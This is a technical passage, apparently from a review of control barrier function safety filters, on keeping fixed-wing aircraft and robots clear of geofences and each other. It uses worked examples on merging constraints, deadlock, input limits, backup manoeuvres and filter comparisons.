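The merged function therefore never overestimates safety, but it can underestimate it by up to ln(N)/κ. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) points out that when more than one function is merged, the result is always strictly below the true minimum, so a smooth merger always rules out some airspace that the separate constraints would allow.

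Molnar and colleagues merged three constraints with κ = 0.007 per metre, so the largest possible loss is ln(3)/0.007, or 157 m, which occurs only where all three distances are equal. Where two are equal and the third is large, the loss is 99 m. Where one distance is zero and the other two are 1,000 m, it is less than 0.3 m. The loss is therefore largest in corners and narrow gaps, where the aircraft has the least room to spare.

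A loss of 157 m is tolerable for a jet at 200 m/s, which covers that distance in about 0.8 seconds. Small drones that may pass within 5 m of each other would need a much larger κ. Raising κ tenfold cuts the loss to 16 m but makes the function bend more sharply where the kink was. In one of Molnar and Ames's examples, the command jumped at the corner of an obstacle when they let κ grow without limit. Very large values can also cause numerical problems in the exponentials. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) avoids the approximation by keeping the exact minimum and maximum and computing with dual numbers, which carry a derivative along with each value.

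The smooth version of OR has the opposite error. It is (1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + … + e^(κh_N)), which can exceed the true maximum by up to ln(N)/κ and so be positive where no requirement holds. A designer has to subtract a buffer to bring the merged set back inside the true one, and ln(N)/κ is always enough. For the rectangle, Molnar and Ames subtracted only ln(2)/κ, because two sides meet at each corner, and the merged set then followed the corners closely.

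### How two valid barriers can conflict

The derivative of the merged function is a weighted average of the individual derivatives:

dh/dt = w₁ dh₁/dt + … + w_N dh_N/dt, with w_i = e^(−κ(h_i − h)).

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the smallest h_i has the largest weight. Problems arise when two functions are similar in size and the same command increases one but decreases the other.

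Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s almost parallel to a fence on its left, while an intruder flies alongside it on the right at the same height. The aircraft is 400 m from the fence after subtracting the margin, and 400 m from the intruder after subtracting the collision radius. Both gaps are closing at 30 m/s. Assume the filter can set the aircraft's acceleration directly, the intruder holds its velocity, and both gains are 0.1 per second. Each extended barrier is then 400 − 30/0.1 = 100 m, so the aircraft is inside both safe sets.

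The extended condition from the previous section, d²h/dt² + 2γ dh/dt + γ²h ≥ 0, becomes d²h/dt² ≥ 2 m/s² for both distances. The aircraft must accelerate to the right at 2 m/s² or more to satisfy it for the fence, and to the left at 2 m/s² or more to satisfy it for the intruder. Either turn is gentle, but no single command can satisfy both conditions. A climb might well save the aircraft, but vertical acceleration is at right angles to both distances, so it does not change their second derivatives at that instant.

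Merging the barriers does not remove the conflict. The two functions are equal, so each has a weight of one half, and the effects of a sideways acceleration cancel. With κ = 0.007, the merged function is about 1 m, which still counts as safe, but it is falling at 30 m/s whatever the filter commands, and the condition allows it to fall at only 0.1 m/s. Here b = 0 and a is negative, which cannot happen with a valid barrier. Near this state, the two effects almost cancel, and the filter's formula produces very large accelerations.

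Molnar and Ames give an exact test for whether conditions conflict when the inputs have no limits. The test covers every weighted sum of the conditions, with non-negative weights, in which the inputs cancel. If what remains is non-negative in every such sum, some command satisfies all the conditions; otherwise, none does. In the example, adding the two conditions cancels the sideways acceleration and leaves −4 m/s², so no command satisfies both.

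Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, use the same test to show that upper and lower limits on a quantity never conflict, provided that the inputs can steer all the limited quantities independently. For an aircraft between two fixed parallel fences, the remainder is proportional to the width of the corridor, which is always positive. The intruder changes this by narrowing the corridor, at 60 m/s in the example. The result also assumes unlimited inputs, which no aircraft has, and it does not cover the position of the seven-state aircraft, because the roll rate does not appear in the position's second derivatives.

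Barrier functions have the control-sharing property if, at every state in their combined safe set, one command satisfies all the barrier conditions. *SafeSpace* (2026) proves that the merged function is then a valid barrier, even with input limits, as long as the shared command respects those limits. It is difficult to show that such a command exists at every state, and Molnar and colleagues call the conditions for a general combination an open problem. Their filter for one intruder and two fences worked in the simulated encounter, but they did not prove that its merged barrier is valid in every encounter.

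### One evasive manoeuvre for every constraint

Choosing a shared command in advance is one way to guarantee that one exists. In *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues derive each barrier from an evasive manoeuvre. Roughly, the function h is the smallest separation two aircraft would reach if both began the manoeuvre now, minus the required distance.

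Barriers for different pairs of aircraft can conflict when each pair has its own manoeuvre. In an example with three aircraft, aircraft 1 meets aircraft 2 and 3, which are approaching side by side. The barrier for aircraft 1 and 2 assumes that everyone turns right, and the barrier for aircraft 1 and 3 assumes that everyone turns left. Each barrier is valid by itself and respects the limits on speed and turn rate. But in one state both barriers are zero, and aircraft 1 would have to turn right at its full rate to satisfy the first condition and left at its full rate to satisfy the second.

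The remedy is to give each aircraft a single planned manoeuvre and use it to build every barrier. The manoeuvres can differ, so one aircraft may turn left while another flies straight and a third turns right. Squires and colleagues prove that these manoeuvres then satisfy all the barrier conditions together throughout the combined safe set, within the actuators' limits.

The theorem allows different safety requirements, so a fence can be added to the requirement to stay clear of other aircraft. If the planned manoeuvre would cross the fence or come too close to the intruder, the state is outside the combined safe set, and the filter has to act earlier to keep the aircraft from reaching it. A poorly chosen manoeuvre makes this set small, so the aircraft loses airspace it could have used safely.

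*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) tries to detect a conflict between conditions before it happens. It defines a margin as the largest amount, in m/s², by which a permitted acceleration can satisfy every condition at once. If the margin is negative, no permitted acceleration satisfies them all. In one test, a drone flying away from two fixed stations had to stay within 500 m of both. Under an ordinary filter, the margin fell from 12.0 to −0.2 m/s² in a single half-second step, although the drone could still have satisfied either condition alone.

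Yang and He's controller compares nine commands, from the ordinary filter's choice to the one with the largest margin. It predicts the margin one step ahead for each and picks the smallest change that keeps the prediction above a threshold. In a simulated mission, four drones had to stay at least 10 m apart and within 850 m of assigned neighbours while one of them flew to a ship. Yang and He ran 20 pairs of flights for each of two ship positions. With the nearer ship, both controllers completed every flight and the new one never intervened. With the ship about 11 percent farther out, the ordinary filter reached a point in all 20 flights where no command was permitted, while the new controller completed all 20. It first intervened between one and two seconds before the ordinary filter failed. This is good evidence that conflict between the limits is often avoidable, but a one-step prediction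 does not guarantee that a permitted command will exist later in the flight.

### Where will the other aircraft go?

Unlike a fence, an intruder moves in ways the filter cannot control. The proof by Molnar and colleagues treats the intruder's position as a known function of time, and in their simulations it flies straight at constant speed. The filter can measure the intruder again at every step instead of relying on an old forecast. The guarantee still depends on knowing the intruder's motion, because the extended condition includes its acceleration, which a constant-velocity model sets to zero. An intruder in a level turn at 45 degrees of bank accelerates sideways at 9.8 m/s². If that acceleration points towards the controlled aircraft, the filter underestimates the correction it needs by the same amount, which is several times the size of the corrections in the example above.

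The cautious alternative is to assume the worst motion of which the intruder is capable. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, trace this approach to work on avoidance control in the 1970s and 1980s, which assumed no cooperation at all. Later work let the vehicles share the task. The choice matters a great deal for the room that each vehicle needs, as a simple case shows. Two vehicles that can stop are closing head-on at 20 m/s. The controlled one can accelerate or brake at 3 m/s² and the other at 1 m/s². The stopping-distance formula v²/(2A), with v as the closing speed and A as the rate at which it falls, gives the room they need:

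| Assumption about the other vehicle | Rate at which the closing speed falls | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| It brakes too | 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| It holds its velocity | 3 m/s² | 67 m |
| It accelerates towards the controlled vehicle | 2 m/s² | 100 m |

If both vehicles could accelerate equally hard, then under the worst-case assumption no distance between them would be safe while the other vehicle could keep gaining speed. A filter that made this assumption about every neighbour would bring dense traffic to a halt. The time barrier of Barthel Sorensen and colleagues makes a milder assumption, that the other vehicle pursues in one particular way.

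*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) uses the cooperative assumption. Its barrier for each pair of robots keeps the closing speed low enough that the two can stop in time if both brake fully. A central computer could enforce all the pairwise conditions, but Wang and colleagues divide each condition so that every robot can enforce its own part. If the acceleration limits are A₁ and A₂, robot 1 takes the share A₁/(A₁ + A₂), so the more agile robot does more of the avoiding.

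A robot that doesn't know its neighbour's acceleration limit can start from a low estimate and raise it as it observes the neighbour's accelerations. The pair stays safe as long as the estimate never exceeds the true limit. The robots may also use different barrier gains. A robot with a large gain holds its course while one with a smaller gain goes round it, which Wang and colleagues compare to an ambulance having priority in traffic.

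Wang and colleagues tested the method with three small wheeled robots, which could accelerate at up to 2.0 m/s², and one large one, limited to 0.5 m/s². The four started at the corners of a rectangle and had to change places diagonally. The formula assigned each small robot 80 percent of the responsibility for avoiding the large one. The small robots turned aside, the large one kept going, and all four arrived. In a simulation, six robots crossed a circle in the same way. The theorem behind these tests guarantees that the robots are safe if their commands satisfy every pairwise condition, but it doesn't guarantee that such commands always exist. Wang and colleagues warn that the conditions can conflict in a crowd.

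### Twenty fixed-wing aircraft with limited communication

Squires and colleagues extend the cooperative approach to aircraft that cannot stop. A central filter for their barriers would need every aircraft's intended command at every step, and sending these could leave too little network capacity for other data. In their alternative, each aircraft senses the position and heading of all the others but does not receive their commands. It calculates how much slack a barrier condition would have if every aircraft flew the shared manoeuvre. Each aircraft in a pair may then deviate from its own part of the manoeuvre as long as it uses no more than half of that slack. If both obey this rule, the condition holds.

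The fixed split can force larger corrections than a central filter would, because an aircraft cannot use the slack its neighbour leaves. But it keeps the problem each aircraft solves small. With 20 aircraft, a central filter must enforce 190 pairwise conditions, while each aircraft in the distributed version enforces 19.

Squires and colleagues simulated 20 aircraft that started on a circle with a radius of 200 m and each had to reach the opposite side. The aircraft flew at 15 to 25 m/s, could turn at up to 13 degrees per second and climb or descend at up to 3.9 m/s, and had to stay at least 5 m apart. The researchers built one set of barriers from a shared turn and another from straight flight at slightly different speeds. With either set, every pair stayed far enough apart, the commands stayed within the limits, and the aircraft reached their waypoints. But with the straight-flight set,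 the aircraft had to start 25 degrees off the direct course, because pointing at the centre would have put them outside the safe set from the beginning.

The model leaves out much that matters in real traffic. It treats turn rate as a direct input, so aircraft can turn without rolling first. The simulation has no sensor noise and no geofence, and every aircraft follows the same rules. If an intruder ignored the shared manoeuvre, the proof would no longer apply. For much larger groups, some researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function instead of deriving one by hand.

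### Deadlock and endless circling

These barriers do not require a vehicle to reach its destination. Wang and colleagues observed that robots with conflicting goals sometimes stopped permanently, safe but unable to finish their tasks. Grover and colleagues define this deadlock as a state in which the filter commands zero velocity while the nominal controller still commands movement. In one of their experiments, three small robots deadlocked, and a person had to separate them.

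Grover and colleagues prove that two robots always deadlock if they meet head-on and each has its goal behind the other on the same line. As with the aircraft flying at right angles to a fence, nothing in the commands favours left or right, so the robots slow down and stop at the minimum distance. Making one robot pursue its goal more aggressively does not help. The number of possible deadlock arrangements grows combinatorially with the number of robots.

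A blocked fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so it keeps moving without making progress, which is called livelock. In the shared turn of Squires and colleagues, aircraft could circle forever and still satisfy every barrier, though the simulated aircraft did not circle this way. The aircraft of Molnar and colleagues, however, flew on along the fence and never rejoined its course. Theory offers less help with livelock than with deadlock. Grover and colleagues leave livelock out because they did not see it in their simulations.

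The simplest remedy is to add a small random disturbance to the commands. This breaks the symmetry, but Grover and colleagues object that nothing prevents the robots from deadlocking again. They instead use the geometry of the deadlock to design a controller that they prove takes the robots out of it and on to their goals. They simulated the controller with two and three robots.

*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) gives each robot an indicator that switches deadlock resolution on when it is needed and off afterwards. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) aims to prevent deadlock by making small changes to the robots' motion before they reach a doorway or an intersection. Its method compared well with others on success and collision rates, but the paper describes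 how to prevent deadlock optimally without central control as an open problem.

Central control makes stronger guarantees possible. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) study robots in straight corridors that cross in a shared zone. At least one robot of every pair must be outside the zone. This requirement combines an "or" within each pair with an "and" across pairs, so Rostomyan and colleagues merge the conditions with the smooth functions described above. They also add a preference to the optimiser's objective that makes one robot of a pair accelerate less than the other, even before a barrier condition restricts either of them, but does not fix the order of crossing. Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on the preferences and the nominal controller under which deadlock cannot occur.

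Their robots can wait outside the zone, but an aeroplane can wait only by circling or by slowing down well in advance. Traffic rules may be a more natural way to break ties between aircraft. Squires and colleagues describe an earlier scheme based on such rules. It had a proof for two vehicles, and in simulation it brought as many as 70 to their destinations without a collision, though it could make them fly conservatively.

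## Does the guarantee survive the limits of the aircraft's controls?

The three barriers for the banking aircraft rest on the assumption that the filter can choose any command. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, describe two common ways of making this assumption. A designer can model the vehicle with unlimited actuator power, or let the filter set the velocity directly, as in the first version of the running example. The second is hardly more realistic, because an instant change of velocity would take infinite force. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such filters may work at low speed, but safety then depends on tuning, and good results in the tested cases don't guarantee safety in others.

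### Commands the aircraft cannot carry out

The extended barrier shows how the assumption fails. In the running example, the filter first acts at 4,000 m and later commands a deceleration of up to 7.4 m/s². If the aircraft can decelerate at no more than 3 m/s², the command exceeds that limit after 1.8 seconds, and from then on no permitted command satisfies the barrier condition.

The designer can cap the command at 3 m/s². Alternatively, the optimiser can treat the limit as fixed and relax the barrier condition to

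dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ,

with the shortfall δ as small as possible. In this example both choices produce the same flight, in which the aircraft brakes at 3 m/s² and crosses the fence at about 130 m/s. The proof of invariance needs dh/dt + γh never to be negative. With a shortfall it can be, and nothing keeps h above zero.

The aircraft was already too close to stop in time before the filter first acted. Stopping from 200 m/s at 3 m/s² takes v²/(2A) = 6,667 m, so braking at 4,000 m was too late. The extended barrier still had a value of 2,000 m there, well inside its supposed safe set.

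Capping a command does no harm when the limited quantity follows that command directly. In the model that Singletary and colleagues use, the load factor (lift divided by weight, which the pilot feels as g) approaches the commanded value with a lag and never overshoots it. Capping the command therefore keeps the load factor within its limits, but position does not follow any command so directly.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for whether any permitted command satisfies a single barrier condition when each control has its own upper and lower limit. The test sets every control to whichever limit raises dh/dt the most and adds up the effects. If the total is too small, no permitted command satisfies the condition. The same test covers limits on how fast a control can move, because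 these only narrow the range the control can reach before the next update.

Even when the test succeeds, capping the controls can produce a command that fails the condition. Suppose two controls contribute equally, the condition requires a total of 3 units, and one control can supply only 1. The formula that ignores limits assigns 1.5 to each. Capping leaves a total of 2.5, although 1 from one control and 2 from the other would satisfy the condition. When the nominal command is within the limits, the algorithm of Autenrieb and colleagues holds any control that reaches its limit and redistributes the remaining correction among the others. It finds the smallest permitted correction in at most as many passes as there are controls. But Autenrieb and colleagues point out that a command satisfying the condition within the limits may exist now and not later. For example, the aircraft at 4,000 m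 passes the test but fails it 1.8 seconds later.

*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) concludes that a barrier designed without regard to the input limits does not guarantee a solution once the optimisation includes those limits. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) restores a solution at the current state by adjusting how fast h may fall. This helps when the original gain was needlessly strict, but it cannot give the aircraft more room to manoeuvre. An aircraft 10 m from the fence and closing at 200 m/s satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh if γ is 20 per second, but it will still cross. As h approaches zero, the gain would have to grow without limit, and the exponential bound from the proof would no longer keep h positive.

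### How much room a turn needs

A fixed-wing aircraft avoids the fence mainly by turning, so the relevant limit is how tightly it can turn. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is

R = V²/(g tan φ).

At 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, the turn radius R is about 4,080 m. In a level turn at the same speed and a load factor of 4, the vertical part of the lift must equal the weight, so cos φ = 1/4. The bank angle is then 75.5 degrees and the radius about 1,050 m. An aircraft flying straight at the fence gets one radius closer to it before turning parallel.

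The distance barrier with a gain of 0.1 per second first acts 2,000 m from the fence, which is too late for the gentler turn. Even if the aircraft could bank to 45 degrees instantly, it would reach the fence in 10.5 seconds, compared with 10 seconds if it flew straight, and would still be closing at 174 m/s when it crossed.

The 4 g turn fits within 2,000 m, though the aircraft has to roll first, and each second of rolling can bring it up to 200 m nearer. But this aircraft cannot meet the barrier condition either. To keep its closing speed to 0.1d while flying at a steady 200 m/s, it would need a sideways acceleration of 20/tan χ m/s², where χ is its angle off the head-on course. The required acceleration is infinite at the start, is still 113 m/s² at ten degrees, and does not fall to the 38 m/s² of the 4 g turn until 28 degrees. The optimiser would therefore find no permitted command while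 the aircraft still had room to escape.

Squires and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two aircraft. If the aircraft are facing each other at the same height and exactly the minimum distance apart, the distance barrier is zero. Even at their minimum speed of 15 m/s, they are closing at 30 m/s, and no turn or climb can change that instantly. The distance between them is therefore not a valid barrier, as it doesn't account for their turning radius and minimum speed.

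### Simulating the way out

A formula for position, speed, bank and every control limit is hard to find by hand. Backup barriers replace it with a simulation that the flight computer repeats at every step. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, apply the method to an aircraft flying at 200 m/s towards a vertical geofence. Their model has eight states, including the roll rate and the load factor, which each follow their commands with a lag of one second. The commanded roll rate may not exceed 90 degrees per second in either direction, and the commanded load factor must stay between −1 and 4. The construction has four steps:

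1. Choose a backup controller whose commands always respect these limits. For the fence, it is a level turn at 45 degrees of bank.
2. Choose a backup set, a small set of safe states that the backup controller never leaves. Here the aircraft circles at constant height, and the centre of the circle is at least one turning radius plus a margin from the fence.
3. Starting from the aircraft's current state, simulate the backup controller for a fixed time T, called the horizon.
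4. Count the current state as safe if the simulated path obeys the geofence throughout and ends in the backup set.

The states that pass form the implicit safe set. The computer tests whether the current state belongs to this set without storing the set or describing it with a formula. The test computes h_I, the smaller of two values: the lowest value of h along the simulated path, and the value at time T of the function that defines the backup set. If h_I is zero or positive, the aircraft is in the implicit safe set.

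Squires and colleagues had already built barriers from evasive manoeuvres on the same principle. Their version has no backup set, so the calculation must cover the manoeuvre for all future time, which is practical only when a formula gives the minimum distance between the aircraft. If both aircraft turn at the same rate, the squared distance between them is a constant plus a sine wave, whose minimum is easy to calculate. The squared distance is a quadratic function of time if they both fly straight.

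In both versions, the filter uses the backup manoeuvre to calculate the barrier but may command something else. Squires and colleagues simulated two aircraft that started two metres apart in height, with a level turn as the backup manoeuvre. The filter still commanded a small change of height to avoid the conflict, because the predicted separation depended on the difference in height.

For the running example, a formula is available if the aircraft can bank instantly. Let χ again be its angle off the head-on course, measured in the direction of the backup turn. Before it flies parallel to the fence, it gets closer by R(1 − sin χ), so

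h_I = d − R(1 − sin χ).

The distance needed for a safe escape follows by setting h_I to zero:

| Angle off the head-on course | Distance needed at 45 degrees of bank | Distance needed in a level 4 g turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 4,080 m | 1,050 m |
| 30 degrees | 2,040 m | 530 m |
| 60 degrees | 550 m | 140 m |
| 90 degrees | 0 m | 0 m |

With the 45-degree turn and a gain of 0.1 per second, the filter first acts on a head-on aircraft at 6,080 m, 2,000 m before the aircraft must be in the full turn. The filter also no longer has to brake. Unlike the earlier barriers, this one favors one turn direction. Turning in the backup direction slows the fall of h_I, and the full backup turn stops it, while turning the other way makes h_I fall faster.

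If the backup controller always turns left and the aircraft is already heading 30 degrees to the right of the head-on course, the aircraft has to swing back through head-on and needs about 6,120 m. Singletary and colleagues choose the side that gives the shorter turn. However, the proofs require the backup command to vary without jumps, and if the controller chose a side afresh at every instant, the command would jump at exactly head-on.

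The horizon must be long enough for the simulated aircraft to reach the backup set. If that set consists of safe circles, the aircraft only has to roll and settle into the turn, which takes a few seconds. Singletary and colleagues define the backup set as the states in which the aircraft has completed a 180-degree turn, which takes about 64 seconds at 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank. A longer horizon can enlarge the implicit safe set and never shrinks it, but it takes more computation.

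### Why the implicit safe set is control invariant

Chen and colleagues give a short proof that works for any vehicle. If the aircraft is in the implicit safe set, then by definition the simulated path stays legal for T seconds and ends in the backup set.

If the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre for one second and the model is exact, it moves one second along the simulated path. A new simulation from that position repeats the rest of the old path and adds one second at the end. The repeated part was already legal, and the added second lies in the backup set because the backup controller keeps the aircraft there. The new path is therefore legal and ends in the backup set, so the aircraft is still in the implicit safe set.

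The argument holds for any length of time and can start again from the new state. The backup controller can therefore keep the aircraft in the implicit safe set forever, using commands that always respect the limits. This makes the set control invariant, as defined in the first section.

The filter will usually command something other than the backup manoeuvre, so it requires dh/dt ≥ −γh at every point on the predicted path, which limits how fast safety can be lost. To see why the backup command meets this condition, consider where the backup manoeuvre would put the aircraft at a fixed time, say noon. If the aircraft is already flying that manoeuvre, its predicted position at noon does not change as the seconds pass. The rate of change of h at that point is therefore zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h is not negative. At the end of the path, the designer must choose the gain so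 that the backup controller satisfies the condition inside the backup set. The optimisation then has at least one solution, the backup command, at every state in the implicit safe set.

Simulating the backup manoeuvre also resolves conflicts between barriers. The computer can check one simulated path against a fence, a minimum height and the predicted track of another aircraft, and the same backup command satisfies all the resulting conditions. This approach generalises the shared manoeuvre of Squires and colleagues.

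A roll command given now changes where the aircraft will be several seconds into the simulated turn, so it appears in the first derivative of h at those later points. The designer therefore also doesn't need backstepping to bring the roll rate into the barrier. Chen and colleagues prove that the command appears in the first derivative for almost every state, if the controls can move the system through a region of full dimension around each state.

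### Three filters for the same set

The implicit safe set does not determine how the filter should act inside it. Van Wijk and colleagues compared three filters on their eight-state aircraft, with a nominal controller that steered toward a point far beyond the fence.

The full quadratic program searches all permitted commands for the one closest to the nominal command. Its constraints depend on how a small change in the current state would alter the simulated path. At every step, the computer must integrate eight differential equations for the path and another 64 for how each of the eight predicted state variables depends on each of the eight current ones, 72 in total. Ames and colleagues warned in 2019 that calculating these gradients becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows.

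Blending avoids both the gradients and the optimisation. It mixes the nominal command u_nom with the backup command u_b:

u = (1 − μ) u_nom + μ u_b, with μ = e^(−η h_I).

The designer chooses the constant η, and μ is 1 if h_I is negative. Far inside the implicit safe set μ is close to zero, and on the edge it is 1, so the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre and cannot leave the set. A mixture of two permitted commands is also permitted if the permitted commands form a convex set, such as a range for each control. The computer only has to integrate the eight equations of the path. Singletary and colleagues chose a filter of this kind for their flights on the modified F-16.

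The weakness of blending is that μ depends only on the aircraft's position, not on the nominal controller's command. With η = 0.001 per metre, an aircraft flying parallel to the fence and 1,000 m inside it has h_I = 1,000 m and μ = 0.37. So the filter gives more than a third of the weight to a turn away from the fence, although the aircraft is in no danger.

The mixture can also oscillate near the edge. The backup command turns the aircraft inward, which raises h_I and gives control back to the nominal controller. The nominal controller then steers toward the fence again. In the simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, μ switched between 0 and 1, and the aircraft rolled back and forth as it flew along the fence. The aircraft never crossed the fence, so the theorem held, but such repeated rolling is undesirable in flight.

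The third filter, optimal interpolation, keeps the mixture but calculates the smallest μ that satisfies the barrier conditions. Take one point on the simulated path. Let a be the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the condition there, negative if it fails, and let c be the same amount for the backup command, which is never negative. The mixture then satisfies the condition by (1 − μ)a + μc. If a is negative, the smallest sufficient value is

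μ = −a/(c − a).

The filter does this for every sampled point and uses the largest result, or zero if the nominal command passes at all of them. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that this is the exact solution, so the computer does not need an optimiser.

In the simplified running example, suppose the aircraft is flying head-on toward the fence at 5,080 m. Then h_I is 1,000 m, and with γ = 0.1 per second it may fall by at most 100 m/s. Flying straight makes h_I fall by 200 m/s, which is 100 m/s too fast, so a = −100. The backup turn keeps h_I constant, which is 100 m/s within the limit, so c = 100. This gives μ = 0.5, an equal mix of straight flight and the backup turn. If the aircraft were flying parallel to the fence with the same h_I, a would be 100 and the filter would not intervene.

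This method still requires computing how the path responds to a change, but only for the two commands it mixes. Each command takes eight equations and the path takes another eight, for a total of 24.

| Filter | Equations integrated at each step | Commands it can choose | Behaviour along the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quadratic program | 72 | Any permitted command | Smooth |
| Blending | 8 | Mixtures, with μ set by h_I | The roll angle oscillates |
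| Optimal interpolation | 24 | Mixtures, with the smallest sufficient μ | Smooth |

The interpolated filter must blend the nominal and backup commands in the same proportion for every control, so it cannot, for example, take the roll command from the backup controller and leave the load factor to the pilot. A separate μ for each control would allow this, but the simple formula would no longer apply. With only one control, and with the nominal and backup commands at its two extremes, the interpolation covers every permitted command and gives exactly the same result as the full program.

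Whether a method solves a quadratic program may matter more than how many equations it integrates. Chen and colleagues timed a backup filter on a quadrotor model with 16 states. Integrating the equations took about 5 ms. Solving the quadratic program took about 28 ms, because each sampled point on the path adds a constraint. The closed formula removes this slower step. It may also make approval easier, since van Wijk and colleagues note that certification rules may exclude software that solves a large optimisation in flight.

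### Compared with the largest possible safe set

The implicit safe set contains only the states from which one particular manoeuvre works. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest control invariant set by solving a partial differential equation, whose solution shows for every state whether any sequence of permitted commands avoids the danger. The usual method solves the equation on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 values per variable, a model with three variables has 125,000 points, and the eight-variable aircraft model would have about 39 trillion. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five variables.

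On small problems, the backup method's safe set can be compared with the largest possible one, and the comparison favours the method when the manoeuvre is well chosen. Chen and colleagues considered a car that must stay in its lane. A backup controller that steered back to the centre while holding its speed gave a safe set clearly smaller than the largest one. When the controller instead braked to a stop and steered harder, the two sets were almost identical. The reachability calculation took 37 seconds in advance, while the backup filter needed no advance calculation and took about 5 ms per step.

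Chen and colleagues also compared the backup method with reachability on two aeroplanes flying at constant speeds, one able to turn and the other holding its heading. A backup manoeuvre that turned away at the maximum rate gave almost the same danger zone as the reachability calculation. The heading had to be fixed because the backup method, as they acknowledge, works poorly against a malicious opponent. Reachability can treat the second aeroplane as an opponent that always makes the worst move, which is an advantage for collision avoidance if the model is small enough.

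Some barriers fall between these approaches because they respect the control limits and still have a formula. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) starts from the same difficulty, that the permitted commands may not be able to keep the system inside the original safe set. It looks for a smaller set within the original and a controller that can keep the system inside it. The filter then doesn't have to simulate a path, but the designer must first find such a set.

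Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, found a barrier function for an aircraft that must not stall, overspeed, pitch too steeply or fly too low. They intended it to override a controller during reinforcement learning. Their evasive manoeuvre levels the wings and raises the nose, while the engine supplies just enough thrust to hold the speed. The barrier for the minimum height subtracts a cautious estimate of the height lost before the descent ends.

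The proof that the manoeuvre respects the limits on thrust, load factor and bank depends on the aircraft's performance. The engine must be able to overcome the extra drag of the pull-up at every permitted speed and pitch angle. In a dive, drag must be large enough to keep the aircraft from speeding up at zero thrust, which limits how steep the permitted dive can be. A designer can check these requirements against performance data before the aircraft flies. The seven-state model, which allowed the aircraft to stop in mid-air, has no equivalent requirements.

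### Safety judged by one manoeuvre

In the running example, using a 45-degree turn instead of a 4 g turn rules out about 3,000 m more airspace in front of the fence on a head-on approach. An aircraft in that strip could still escape with the tighter turn, but the filter does not classify it as safe. However, in the model of van Wijk and colleagues, the tighter turn would use the whole permitted load factor, leaving none to correct a loss of height.

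Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify a different kind of caution that remains even with a good backup manoeuvre. The filter checks the safety of the backup manoeuvre, although the safety of the nominal controller's own plan is often more relevant. In one of their simulations, a car drives along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane. The backup manoeuvre is a change to an empty lane further over. As the other vehicle begins to block that manoeuvre, the filter makes the car change lanes early, although it could have driven straight on.

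Kim and colleagues compared the backup barrier with two methods that simulate the nominal controller as well as the backup controller. Model predictive shielding simulates the nominal controller for one time step, followed by the backup controller. If that path is safe, it passes the nominal command, and if not, it switches to the backup manoeuvre. This is close to how Auto GCAS works. The other method, gatekeeper, tests many switching times and keeps using the nominal controller if any of them gives a safe path.

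In a second simulation, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to retreat into a side pocket. The averages below come from five runs in each setting:

| Method | Nominal command passed, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Nominal command passed, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier | 28.8% of the time | No | 60.8% of the time |
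| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass and then left, because the computer had calculated that a safe retreat or the goal would be within reach later. Both settings favour gatekeeper because the backup manoeuvre leads away from where the nominal controller is going. The difference between the methods should be smaller when the manoeuvre and the controller lead in roughly the same direction. Gatekeeper also behaves almost like model predictive shielding if its search is too short.

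The extra freedom depends on predicting the nominal controller's actions several seconds ahead, which the central theorem did not require. A computer cannot simulate a human pilot's decisions, and it can simulate a learned policy only if it can also predict the observations the policy will receive. gatekeeper also switches completely between the two controllers, so it loses the gradual correction that made barrier functions attractive.

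All of these filters rely on the simulated aircraft turning like the real one. If the real aircraft rolls more slowly or turns less tightly than the model, the filter will classify some states as safe even though the backup manoeuvre from them would cross the fence. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses one form of this problem, where the model has unknown parameters that the controller estimates as it runs.

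## What survives errors in the model, the timing and the position data?

The proofs so far apply to the aircraft that the filter's equations describe. A real aircraft flies in wind, its computer issues commands at intervals, and its navigation system only estimates its position. These errors weaken the guarantee in different ways, and compensating for some takes far more airspace than for others.

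### Wind and input-to-state safety

Suppose that a wind of 10 m/s blows towards the fence in the running example and the filter assumes still air. The filter still keeps the commanded closing speed at or below γh, but the true closing speed is up to 10 m/s higher, so

dh/dt ≥ −γh − 10.

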